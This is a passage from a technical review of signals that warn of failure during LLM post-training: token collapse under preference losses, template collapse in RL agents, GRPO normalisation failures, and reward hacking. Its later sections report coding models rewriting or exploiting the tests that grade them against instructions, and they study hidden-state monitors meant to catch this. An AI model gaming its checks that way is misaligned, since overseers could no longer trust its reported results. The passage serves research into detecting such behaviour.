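A shift can be large without changing which token ranks first. At each position, the researchers calculated a ratio they call the dose, which is the advantage the shift gives the dominant token divided by the lead the original model's top token had over the dominant token. When the dose is above 1, the shift alone is enough to make the dominant token rank first. Across 510 snapshots from collapsing runs, the dominant token ranked first at most positions only when the median dose was at least 1.

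A high dose does not guarantee collapse, however. In Llama-3.2-3B, the third model that did not collapse, the median dose for the ordinary fragment "e" reached 2.75, but "e" was the top token at only 29% of positions and the text stayed nearly as fluent as before. The position-specific part of the change can evidently counteract the shared shift.

The loss function mattered as much as the model. In these UltraFeedback runs, the last column gives the share of prompts on which a reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's:

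| Loss | Training length | Demand (nats per token) | Length of shift | Median dose | Degenerate samples | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 84 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking, reference model added | 1× | 42 | 79 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 114 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 3× | 2.4 | 85 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, from a fine-tuned model | 3× | 3.0 | 77 | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
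| DPO | 1× | 0.3 | 14 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 3× | 0.3 | 44 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

SimPO is a preference loss that averages log-probabilities per token and uses no reference model. The run that started from a fine-tuned model used Llama-3-8B, and the others used Llama-2-7B.

A loss's demand is the margin at which its gradient has almost vanished. For a logistic loss, the gradient falls to about 1% of its initial size once the scaled margin reaches 5. With per-token averages and $\beta=0.12$, this requires a gap of $5/0.12\approx 42$ nats per token. Standard DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole answer, so with $\beta=0.1$ it requires a total gap of 50 nats, or only about 0.3 nats per token for an average answer of 182 tokens.

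On this account, DPO's summed scores, rather than its reference model, protect it from collapse. The second row supports this, because adding a reference model to the per-token loss changed almost nothing. But demand doesn't fully explain the collapse. In the original model, the top token scored a median of 17.5 nats above the eventual winner, far more than SimPO's demand of 2.4. SimPO still collapsed when it trained all the weights for three times as long.

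### How early the shift gives a warning

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues tested whether the shift could serve as an early warning, using snapshots taken every 50 steps from nine models that collapsed. In seven of them, the token that eventually took over was already among the eight tokens that gained most from the shift, up to 1,200 steps before it became dominant. Accuracy on held-out rankings had levelled off long before and showed no sign of the collapse.

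This lead time is promising, but the researchers read the signal only from completed runs, when they already knew which token to look for. Even in healthy runs, any shift has eight tokens that gain most from it, so a live monitor would need a threshold on the size of the gain. The study does not set one or report a false-alarm rate.

The length of the shift would be a poor substitute. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the driving data produced a shift of length 56 without any dominant token. SimPO produced a shift of 114, compared with 84 for the run that collapsed on the same data, but SimPO's answers had instead deteriorated into strings of unrelated words. A Llama-2 run on the driving data, with a penalty on the shift's largest logit gains, reached 116 without collapsing onto a token.

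The dose did better, passing 1 before the takeover in all nine models and staying below 0.2 in three healthy runs with summed scores. An alarm at 1 would still have gone off for Llama-3.2-3B. It would also have to check many candidate tokens, since nobody knows in advance which one will take over.

Signals that take less compute might work as well. The dominant token took 100 to 300 steps to go from ranking first at a tenth of the positions to ranking first at most of them, so a team that checked the top tokens on a fixed text every 50 steps could catch the takeover in progress. Another possible signal is the log-probability of the preferred responses, which is already computed for the loss. It fell by 11 nats per token in the Llama-2 driving run, but it rose slightly in Gemma-2-9B despite the collapse, so a team watching for a drop would have missed that case.

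The researchers predicted one collapse in advance, without using hidden states. In two runs that trained all of Llama-2's weights, the collapse began when the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far reached about $1.7\times10^{-4}$. From this they predicted that a third run would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it collapsed at step 250. The rule applies to one model and one kind of training, but any hidden-state alarm for the same setup should be able to outperform it.

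### What a shared shift does to the spectrum

*ECHO* does not report effective rank. The effect of a shared shift on the spectrum nevertheless follows from the definitions, in a derivation that goes beyond the published study. If every hidden state moves by $b$, so does their mean $\bar h$:

$$(h_i+b)-(\bar h+b)=h_i-\bar h$$

The centred states are unchanged, and so are their covariance matrix, effective rank, participation ratio, stable rank and decay exponent. This holds for any $b$, even one large enough to make the model repeat a single token forever.

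Without centring, the matrix behind the spectrum is the covariance $C$ plus a term for the mean:

$$M=C+(\bar h+b)(\bar h+b)^\top$$

Consider hidden states with four activations, a mean of zero and a variance of 0.25 in each direction, so that the variances sum to 1. Both the centred and uncentred effective ranks are 4. A shift of length 3 adds $3^2=9$ to one eigenvalue, which makes the eigenvalues 9.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. Their shares are 0.925 and three of 0.025, and the uncentred effective rank is

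$$\exp\big(-0.925\ln 0.925-3\times 0.025\ln 0.025\big)\approx 1.42$$

The centred value is still 4.

An uncentred spectrum is also an unreliable alarm, because the hidden states of real language models usually have a large mean before training starts. If the states in the example already had a mean of length 3, a further shift of length 3 at right angles to it would lower the uncentred effective rank only from 1.42 to 1.23. A shift of the same length directly opposite to the mean would cancel it and raise the effective rank to 4, so the hidden states would appear to have spread out. Average cosine similarity has the same weakness, since it also depends mainly on the mean.

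In practice, the centred spectrum may change somewhat during a collapse, because the shift is never perfectly uniform. Normalisation can also change it. Rescaling the shifted states in the example to a fixed length would remove most of the variation along the shift and lower the centred effective rank from 4 to about 3. Nobody has measured how large these effects are in the collapsed models.

The effective-rank formula used for the Tülu 3.1 results assumes centred hidden states, so the rise in effective rank during DPO doesn't show whether there was a shared shift. A team can check for one by tracking the mean hidden state on a fixed test text and multiplying its change by $W$ to see which tokens it favours.

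### Shared shifts and falling likelihood in online RL

*ECHO* tested offline preference training, not online RL, where the model is graded on its own answers. But GRPO's reward has a related limitation. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (Jha, Liao et al., 2026) shows that the reward gives no gradient for or against a weight change that shifts the average log-probability per token equally for every answer in a group. For example, if two answers have advantages of +1 and −1, a change that raises both answers' averages by 0.3 contributes $0.3-0.3=0$.

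Sampling new answers during training provides some protection that offline training lacks. If a shift makes the model write nonsense in some of its answers, those answers receive lower rewards and the next updates counteract the shift. This protection disappears when every answer in a group fails, although a KL penalty could still pull the model back.

A shared shift can also help. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) froze Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used RL to train a single vector, added to the last layer's output at every position. The vector closed more than half the gap in mathematics accuracy between the starting model and full RL training. It mainly made the model begin its answers with "To", and appending "To" to each prompt recovered about three quarters of the vector's gain. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained a vector at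 every layer and matched fully trained models on standard benchmarks.

Image generators show a similar pattern. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) fitted fixed vectors to six RL-trained models and recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain in reward. An alarm that treated every shared shift favouring one token as a failure would therefore stop some useful runs.

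Likelihood displacement occurs in online RL. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search engine (*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*). In one run, the likelihood of correct answers declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward kept rising. The likelihood then fell sharply, the gradients surged, and training collapsed.

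Deng and colleagues attribute the decline partly to wrong answers that resemble correct ones. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that returned the same documents as a correct answer's search. Penalising the whole answer therefore also penalised a good first search. Token entropy rose before the collapse, so an alarm for falling entropy would not have gone off. The average answer length barely changed.

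The likelihood of correct answers is easy to log, and in this run it started to fall about 60 steps before the sharp decline. But the study sets no alarm threshold and gives no false-alarm rate. False alarms could be common, because *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that this likelihood often barely rises, or even falls, under GRPO.

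### Anisotropic channels under supervised tuning and GRPO

Jha and colleagues looked for individual activations, which they call channels, whose mean was unusually far from zero. Within each layer, they took the absolute value of every channel's mean, then found the median $m$ of these values and their median distance $s$ from $m$. They count a channel as anisotropic if its absolute mean exceeds $m+6s$.

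About 5% of the channels in Qwen2.5-1.5B met this rule, and the model depended on them heavily. Zeroing them in a fine-tuned version raised its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, to 2.4 million from 10.4. Zeroing the same number of other channels raised it to only 38. Centring subtracts the averages that define these channels, so a centred spectrum could fail to show an important change in them.

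When both started from the same pretrained model, supervised fine-tuning caused more change than GRPO in which channels met the rule. In a separate GRPO run that started from a fine-tuned model, channels that didn't meet the rule changed more, relative to their initial size, than channels that did. Part of that difference may come from measuring change relative to initial size, since a change of 1 is 2% of an activation of 50 but 50% of an activation of 2.

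A training experiment avoids this problem. The researchers froze Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and used GRPO to learn one multiplier per channel. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 64.5% to 65.1% when they trained only the anisotropic channels, to 67.5% with a matched set of other channels, and to 70.0% with all channels. Most of the gain from RL therefore came from the other channels. None of these experiments followed a run until it collapsed, so it is unknown whether the anisotropic channels change beforehand.

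Comparing single runs also misses how much repeated runs of the same recipe vary. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured this variation in Qwen3-1.7B, using a map of which internal features are active together. They measured the distance between maps by comparing the 10,000 strongest links in each, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no links in common). Supervised runs were 0.057 to 0.061 from the starting model but only 0.034 to 0.038 from each other, so supervised fine-tuning had a clear effect. GRPO runs were no farther from the starting model than from each other, although GRPO had improved accuracy on the task. A team would need several healthy runs of the same recipe to learn how much such a measure normally varies before treating a change in it as a warning.

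## Multi-turn agents whose reasoning stops depending on the input

A multi-turn agent reads an observation, writes some reasoning, takes an action and then reads the result. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) found that RL can make this reasoning generic. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, an agent might write for every board that it should plan ahead and avoid trapping a box in a corner. If it words this differently each time, its reasoning looks varied but doesn't depend on where the boxes are. The paper calls this failure template collapse, and its summary for general readers compares it to a student fitting every question into one memorised essay.

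### Why token entropy can stay steady

Let $X$ be everything the model has read before it starts to reason, and $Z$ the reasoning it writes. A standard identity splits the variety of the reasoning into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X)$$

$H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the reasoning when the prompt is unknown, and $H(Z\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains when the prompt is known. Their difference is the mutual information $I(X;Z)$, which measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt.

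Suppose there are eight equally common prompts, and the model has four equally likely lines of reasoning for each, with none shared between prompts. Then $H(Z)=\ln 32\approx 3.47$ nats, $H(Z\mid X)=\ln 4\approx 1.39$ and $I(X;Z)=\ln 8\approx 2.08$. If the model starts to use the same four lines for every prompt, the mutual information drops to zero but $H(Z\mid X)$ is still 1.39. Training software computes token entropy conditional on the prompt, so it reflects only $H(Z\mid X)$ and does not change.

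Measuring the variety of the whole batch would reveal the change in this case, because 32 texts have become four. But if the model used all 32 lines for every prompt, $H(Z)$ would stay at 3.47 while the mutual information fell to zero, and token entropy would rise. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in training runs without their remedy, where entropy jumped as the reasoning lost its connection to the input.

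### Matching each trace to its prompt

Nobody can compute the mutual information of long texts exactly, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a matching test. They take a batch of $P$ prompts with $G$ reasoning traces for each, and compute the model's log-probability for every trace under every prompt:

$$L_{i,k,j}=\log p_\theta(Z_{i,k}\mid X_j)$$

Here $Z_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th trace written for prompt $i$. Retrieval accuracy is the share of traces that are most probable under their own prompt. If the reasoning does not depend on the prompt, accuracy falls to chance, which is $1/P$ for a batch of $P$ prompts, or about 1.6% for 64 prompts. The main experiments used eight prompts with 16 traces each, so chance was 12.5%.

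A continuous version takes a trace's log-probability under its own prompt and subtracts the log of its average probability across all the prompts. Both versions reuse traces from training and need no second model. However, scoring 128 traces under eight prompts takes 1,024 likelihoods, while ordinary training needs 128.

Wang and colleagues mainly trained Qwen2.5-3B, for up to 400 steps, on tasks that included Sokoban, crossing a slippery grid, mathematics and online shopping. Retrieval accuracy declined before task success did, and they describe this decline as an early warning. They do not report how many steps earlier it declined, set an alarm threshold or count false alarms.

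They also compared runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and filter settings. The rank correlation with task success reached +0.39 for one of the mutual-information scores and lay between −0.11 and −0.14 for the entropy measures. The score is clearly better than entropy, but this correlation accounts for only about 15% of the variance in the ranks and does not measure timing.

The score can be very misleading for individual runs. In one set of Sokoban experiments, Wang and colleagues varied how they chose training prompts and recorded retrieval accuracy at the step where success peaked. The run with the highest retrieval accuracy, 91%, collapsed to below 1% success at some point in training, while the run with the lowest, 36%, never collapsed and achieved the best success rate, 45%.

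One possible reason is that the test measures whether a trace identifies its prompt, which a trace can do without reasoning about it. An agent that copied out the positions of the boxes and then recited a template would pass. The continuous score also depends on length. A trace's average probability across $P$ prompts is at least $1/P$ of its probability under its own prompt, so the score for the whole trace cannot exceed $\ln P$. With eight prompts, the limit per token is about 0.010 nats for a trace of 200 tokens and 0.042 for one of 50. Shorter reasoning can therefore raise the per-token score by itself, and reasoning did get shorter in all eight runs with plotted lengths. One of those runs used the proposed remedy, so shorter reasoning is also a weak warning sign.

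### Low reward variance

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to prompts on which every attempt earns about the same reward. For a prompt $x$ with $G$ attempts, the part of the gradient that comes from the task is

$$g_{\text{task}}(x)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}A_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_k\mid x)$$

where $\tau_k$ is an attempt and $A_k$ its reward minus the group's mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of this gradient is at most $C\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x)}$, where $C$ is the root-mean-square length of the individual gradients. When the rewards barely differ, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, which do not depend on reward, therefore dominate the update. On this account they gradually replace reasoning about the particular input with fluent, varied text that would suit any input.

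Measured gradients fit the first half of the account. When the researchers sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the task gradient grew with the variance, while the gradient from the penalty and bonus stayed flat. The second half is less certain. A KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model, whose reasoning presumably does depend on the prompt, so it is unclear why the penalty would erase that dependence.

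They also trained four Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the prompts ranked by reward variance. From the highest quarter to the lowest, success was 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, and the mutual-information score fell from 0.95 to 0.73. Entropy fell only from 2.02 to 1.87, so it barely reflected the difference in success. The quarters probably differ in difficulty as well as variance, since a prompt has low variance when the agent always fails or always succeeds.

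The remedy is to train at each step on the prompts with the highest reward variance. With PPO, this raised peak success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, and the average over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%, but with GRPO, success on the slippery grid fell by three points.

Reward variance also takes much less compute than the matching test, because it is calculated from the rewards alone. Its rank correlation with task reward was 0.63, although that figure and the 0.39 come from different comparisons. Wang and colleagues stopped any run whose reward variance stayed below 10% of its initial level for five steps. This rule could stop a successful run by mistake, because reward variance also disappears when an agent solves every prompt.

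### An alarm for agents that seek predictability

The bound on the task gradient holds when the algorithm only subtracts the mean reward. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which can turn a negligible difference in reward into a full-sized update. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how badly this can end. (This Wang is an independent researcher, not one of the RAGEN-2 team.)

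The agents did household tasks in a text-based simulator, earning a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. Because successes were rare, Wang added a bonus for predicting the next observation. At each step, the bonus was 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy. These changes add up to the net change over the episode, so the total bonus can never exceed 0.1, which looks harmless beside a reward of 10.

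But suppose all four attempts at a task fail, and their bonuses are 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. The mean is 0.03 and the standard deviation about 0.022, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Making the bonuses ten times smaller shrinks the standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages stay the same. Wang's software normalised the rewards of single steps instead of whole episodes, but the bonus's coefficient cancels there too, as long as the bonus accounts for most of the variation.

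All eleven runs that used this bonus with the usual normalisation collapsed, across the household tasks and a shopping task. On the household tasks, the agents learned to predict their next observation perfectly but completed none of the tasks. In a replay, one collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. It also made far fewer invalid moves than the healthy agent, so it would have scored better on a formatting check. Removing only the division by the standard deviation raised the success rate to 51.6%, close to the 49.5% of an agent trained without the bonus.

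Wang's alarm goes off once a run has met three conditions:

- token entropy has declined;
- prediction accuracy has reached 0.95;
- episodes last at least 95% of the maximum length.

Entropy alone would have failed as a warning sign. It fell to 0.095 in the run that the change of normalisation had rescued, and in another run it reached 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%.

Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs, then applied the rule once, unchanged, to 14 others. Three of those collapsed, and the rule flagged all three, 73, 53 and 13 steps before their success rates fell to almost zero and stayed there. The runs were planned for 150 steps. The rule also flagged one of the 11 runs that did not collapse. A larger evaluation later measured that run's success rate at 38.6%, compared with 42.9% for the matching run without a bonus, so the alarm may not have been entirely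 false.

This is a proper held-out test, which is rare in this field, but it is small. The rule caught all three collapses, which is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%, and raised an alarm on one of 11 healthy runs, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 41% (95% intervals). Two of the healthy runs had also been used to shape the rule. All three collapses used the same model and task as some of the calibration runs, with a different group size or bonus coefficient. Several other collapses finished later, and Wang never scored the rule on them.

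The lead times also overstate how useful the warnings were. Wang measured them back from the point where success had almost vanished, but no intervention tried after the decline began saved a run. For example, changing the normalisation of a collapsed agent left its success rate at zero for the next 50 steps. In the original run with the same model, success began to decline around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. If the other runs declined at a similar pace, a warning 13 steps before that point came too late to help.

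Few teams could adopt the rule as it stands, because it relies on prediction accuracy, which requires an agent trained to predict. It also missed, by design, a related failure in which episodes did not run to the maximum length. Two larger agents collapsed this way when Wang trained them on the predictions through an additional loss instead of a reward.

### The Mirrored Entanglement Index

Another early warning that doesn't use spectral statistics comes from single-turn RLVR. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026), a different team from the one behind VERL, studied runs whose accuracy improves for a while and then drops abruptly. They saw this with GRPO and four other recipes, on both Qwen and Phi models, and attribute it to the model concentrating on a single strategy.

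They define a strategy by how answers respond to training. Two answers to a prompt belong together if an update that favours one also favours the other, and if both react alike to updates on the remaining answers. When one strategy takes over, the weight gradients of the sampled answers become similar. Storing those gradients takes too much memory, so the index uses $v_i$, the gradient of answer $i$'s log-probability with respect to the model's token scores. For $G$ answers to one prompt,

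$$\text{MEI}=\frac{\big\|\sum_{i=1}^{G} v_i\big\|^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}\|v_i\|^2}=1+\frac{2\sum_{i<j}v_i\cdot v_j}{\sum_{i}\|v_i\|^2}$$

The index is 1 if the gradients are perpendicular to one another and $G$ if they are identical. When the gradients all have the same length, the index equals 1 plus $G-1$ times their average cosine similarity, so it measures the anisotropy of gradients instead of hidden states.

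The alarm threshold is 1.013, three standard deviations above normal for two models before RL. Huang and colleagues used 16 answers per prompt, so the threshold corresponds to an average cosine of only 0.0009. In a GRPO run, the index crossed the threshold early in training, then rose sharply shortly before accuracy collapsed. They do not report how many steps of warning this gave or a false-alarm rate.

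These runs kept improving for some time after the early crossing, so a team that stopped at the first alarm could lose much of the benefit of training. The later surge might be a more useful signal, but the study sets no threshold for it. The index stayed low under Mesh Learning, the researchers' own method. This is reassuring, but it does not settle the false-alarm rate, because that method explicitly balances strategies. An alarm could be false on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, because the researchers' theory allows a model to concentrate on one strategy there without collapsing.

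Huang and colleagues prove that concentration on one strategy makes the weight gradients similar, and that similar score gradients imply similar weight gradients. They do not prove the converse of the second result, that similar weight gradients imply similar score gradients. Without it, a collapse could occur without showing up in the score gradients, so an alarm based on them would not be reliable.

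### Splitting the spectrum by prompt

None of these three warnings uses the spectrum of hidden states, but the identity for entropy has a close spectral counterpart. What follows is an inference from the definitions, not a published result. Let $h_{i,k}$ be a hidden state for the $k$-th answer to prompt $i$, $\bar h_i$ the mean for that prompt and $\bar h$ the mean over everything. The covariance matrix is then exactly the sum of a part between prompts and a part within them:

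$$C=\underbrace{\frac{1}{P}\sum_i(\bar h_i-\bar h)(\bar h_i-\bar h)^\top}_{C_{\text{between}}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{PG}\sum_{i,k}(h_{i,k}-\bar h_i)(h_{i,k}-\bar h_i)^\top}_{C_{\text{within}}}$$

The cross terms vanish because deviations from a prompt's own mean add up to zero. LiDAR splits variance the same way for image models, using views of an image instead of answers to a prompt.

Ordinary effective rank uses only the total, $C$, and can miss template collapse completely. Consider two prompts with four answers each and hidden states with two activations:

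| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Variance between prompts | Variance within prompts | Total effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, −1) | (−1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After | (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Before the collapse, the first activation shows which prompt the model is answering. Afterwards, both prompts produce the same four hidden states. As in Agrawal and colleagues' shuffling example, the vectors are only rearranged, so no statistic of the total spectrum changes, even though the share of variance between prompts falls from half to zero.

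A monitor would have to track that share, the trace of $C_{\text{between}}$ divided by the trace of $C$. The effective rank of $C_{\text{between}}$ would not be enough, because it doesn't change when the differences between prompts shrink equally in every direction.

Even if the reasoning ignores the prompt, the average of a few answers differs from prompt to prompt by chance. If all the answers are independent draws from one distribution, the expected share is about $(P-1)/(PG-1)$ for $P$ prompts with $G$ answers each. This is 5.5% with eight prompts and 16 answers each, but almost 50% with 64 prompts and two answers each. A total of 128 answers could therefore give a useful measurement or a nearly useless one, depending on how they are split among prompts.

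If the prompt is still in the network's input, the hidden states may encode it even while the text ignores it, so the share could stay high throughout a template collapse. Running the traces through a frozen model without their prompts would avoid this but measure only the text, as the matching test already does. To look for a change inside the network, a team could attach the same fixed set of traces to every prompt and run all the combinations through each checkpoint. A falling share would then mean that the network itself distinguishes the prompts less. Whether this happens before the reasoning becomes generic is an open question.

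No published study seems to have tracked this split during RL fine-tuning. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) considers hidden states on a fixed set of inputs across successive training stages. It argues that repeated updates in similar directions should lower the participation ratio even as performance improves, but this argument is about the total covariance, not the split.

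The most closely related work is *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026), which splits the variance of hidden states by token instead of by prompt. In 13 of 14 models, 79% to 91% of the variance was between occurrences of the same token in different contexts. During pretraining, the variance between broad categories of token rose early, then fell partway back while the models' predictions kept improving. Variance between groups can therefore shrink in a healthy run, so a fall in the share of variance between prompts would need the same checks against false alarms as any other statistic.

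## Reward hacking in chat and coding models

A model that hacks its reward can still give varied responses that depend on the details of each prompt, so the spectrum of its hidden states need not narrow. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues sort hacks by what the model exploits. Chat models typically exploit surface features that a reward model scores highly, such as length, flattery or polite formatting. Coding models can also tamper with their environment, such as by rewriting the tests used to grade them. Researchers have looked for both kinds of hacking in hidden states, mostly with methods other than spectral statistics.

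### Energy loss in chat models

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, measured how much the last layer of a chat model shrinks its hidden states. They define a layer's energy loss as

$$\Delta E(x)=\|h^{\text{in}}(x)\|_1-\|h^{\text{out}}(x)\|_1$$

where the L1 norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the activations. If a layer turns (3, −1, 2) into (2, −1, 1), the L1 norm drops from 6 to 4 and the energy loss is 2. For a whole answer, they average the loss over its tokens.

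Energy loss measures the size of hidden states, not their spectrum. If every hidden state leaving the layer became half as long, energy loss would rise but effective rank would stay the same. Energy loss also rises when a hidden state leaving the layer keeps the same length but concentrates on fewer activations, because its L1 norm falls. For a hidden state with four activations and a length of 1, the L1 norm is 2 if all four are equal and 1 if only one is non-zero. This change occurs within a single hidden state, whereas effective rank describes how a set of hidden states differ from one another.

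Miao and colleagues trained Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B with PPO on general dialogue and summarising Reddit posts. To find hacked answers in the dialogues, they asked GPT-4 whether an answer strayed from the question, refused a harmless request or repeated itself at length. On a sample of 200 cases, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time.

In all four models, the last layer's energy loss rose gradually during RL, largely because the hidden states leaving the layer became smaller. Hacked answers had a higher energy loss than normal answers from the same model. Earlier layers showed similar trends, but less consistently.

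This links energy loss to hacking but does not establish it as an early warning. Energy loss rises throughout RL, including the early stage when answers are still improving. Even normal answers from the RL-trained models generally had higher energy loss than the supervised model's answers. An alarm would need a threshold above which the rise is excessive, but Miao and colleagues do not set one, and they report no lead time or false-alarm rate.

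Part of the difference may also come from the text of the answers, because each model was measured on its own. Running the hacked answers through the supervised model would show how much of the energy loss depends on RL.

### A bound that depends on variance

Miao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why energy loss should accompany hacking. Their theorem limits the mutual information $I(X;Y)$ between prompt and answer:

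$$I(X;Y)\le\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta E(X)+\alpha)^2\big]+\ln\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is any positive constant and $\alpha$ is the average L1 norm of the layer's outputs minus that of its inputs. They conclude that as long as energy loss is below $-\alpha$, raising it lowers the bound, so the answer can depend less on the prompt.

However, $-\alpha$ is defined as the average energy loss, so the expectation in the bound is the variance of the energy loss, which does not depend on its overall level. Losses of 1, 2 and 3 on three prompts have the same variance as losses of 11, 12 and 13. If RL raised the energy loss equally on every prompt, the bound would not change, so the theorem cannot explain why a general rise would matter.

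The bound also fails in a simple case. If a layer passes every hidden state through unchanged, its energy loss is always zero and the bound reduces to $\ln\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$. With $\sigma=0.1$ this is −1.38, but mutual information is never negative. One cause is a proof step that wrongly assumes an infinitely narrow probability density cannot exceed 1.

The experimental results do not depend on the theorem. Miao and colleagues measured how much the prompt lowers an answer's perplexity, as a share of its perplexity without the prompt. An answer with a perplexity of 20 without the prompt and 5 with it would score 0.75. Answers with excessive energy loss scored lower, so they depended less on the prompt. The score needs only two likelihood calculations per answer, and a team worried about irrelevant answers could track it directly.

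### Penalising energy loss

Their remedy, EPPO, subtracts a penalty from each answer's reward. The penalty is proportional to the absolute difference between the trained model's energy loss on that prompt and the supervised model's. GPT-4 then compared EPPO's answers with those of other training methods. These are the results for Llama3-8B on Anthropic-Helpful, a set of requests for help:

| EPPO compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
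|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 76% | 17% | 7% |
| PPO with a length penalty | 69% | 22% | 9% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 59% | 30% | 11% |

Human annotators also preferred EPPO to PPO with a KL penalty on AlpacaFarm, another set of prompts, by 49% to 19%. The advantage was much smaller with Mistral-7B on prompts that test harmlessness, where EPPO won 36% of comparisons and lost 34%.

GPT-4's ratings fell sharply late in training for ordinary PPO but not for EPPO. The KL penalty also prevented the late decline, but it limited the gains. Training software already logs KL divergence, so it is the obvious alternative to energy loss as a warning signal, but Miao and colleagues compared the two only as penalties. Energy loss also stops being an independent monitor once it is penalised, as does any statistic included in the reward.

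### A detector fitted before RL

A trained detector looks for one behaviour that researchers labelled in advance. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) tested whether a detector fitted before RL could recognise hacking that became common only afterwards.

They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and a public environment in which models solve programming problems. The test software has three flaws. A program can return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit before the tests run, or alter the test report. The prompt describes all three flaws and includes an instruction not to use them. Before RL, the model exploited the flaws in 5 of 1,995 answers. After 360 RL steps, a text search flagged 970 answers for exploiting them.

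Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the detector without using answers from the later model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write 1,035 examples of reasoning and code, in which the writer used an exploit, considered one but rejected it, or never mentioned one. They ran these texts through the original model and recorded its hidden states at layer 11. A small network learned to compress the hidden states up to each token into 128 numbers, to predict the next set of 128, and to use the first number as a hacking score.

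On the later model's own answers, the detector separated hacking tokens from others with an AUROC of 0.995. This figure excludes passages in which the model only considered an exploit, which are probably the hardest to classify. The detector flagged an answer if at least 20 of its tokens scored above 0.7. It caught all 278 hacked answers in the test set and also flagged 14 of the 275 others. Ten of those 14 contained exploit-related reasoning, and in one of them the model committed to an exploit but the answer ended before any code.

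This is strong evidence that a detector can keep working after an RL update, but it has some limits. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose the alarm threshold after inspecting the later model's answers, and the detection test covers one update of one model. The detector was also trained on the same three exploits it was tested on. Simple text rules could find those exploits in the final code, and the same rules supplied the labels for whole answers. The detector would be more valuable if it caught exploits that nobody had written a rule for, but the main detection test didn't include any.

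The result also does not show that the detector would give a warning as training progresses. The experiment tested detection on the model after step 360, when almost half its answers were hacked, and did not track the detector's alarms through the original run to see when they first increased. False alarms would be a greater problem when hacking first appears. If 100 of 10,000 answers were hacked and the error rates stayed the same, the detector would flag those 100 and about 500 others.

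The study does show an early signal within individual answers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained a second version of the network without hacking labels, grouped its outputs into clusters, and lined up the 278 hacked answers at the first token labelled as hacking. On average, the network's output began to resemble the hacking-related clusters before that token. But they used labelled answers from the later model to decide which clusters were hacking-related, so a team could not have prepared this measure before RL. The text before that token can also discuss the exploit, in which case an ordinary text monitor might flag it just as soon.

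### Concept directions that survive RL

A detector that works after RL must rely on features of the hidden states that training preserves. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) measured how stable such features are. They used GRPO to train Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on programming problems and let the models rewrite the function that ran the tests.

For each of three concepts (taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated), they wrote 80 pairs of everyday sentences that differed only in that concept. They used 60 of the pairs to find a concept direction, which is the average difference between the hidden states of the two sentences. For every concept, the direction correctly identified the sentence that expressed it in all of the other 20 pairs.

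They then recalculated the directions after RL. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions was at least 0.99 for all three concepts, which corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees or less. This held for models that had learned to hack and for those trained without access to the tests. RL therefore seems to have changed how often the models took shortcuts much more than how they represented the idea.

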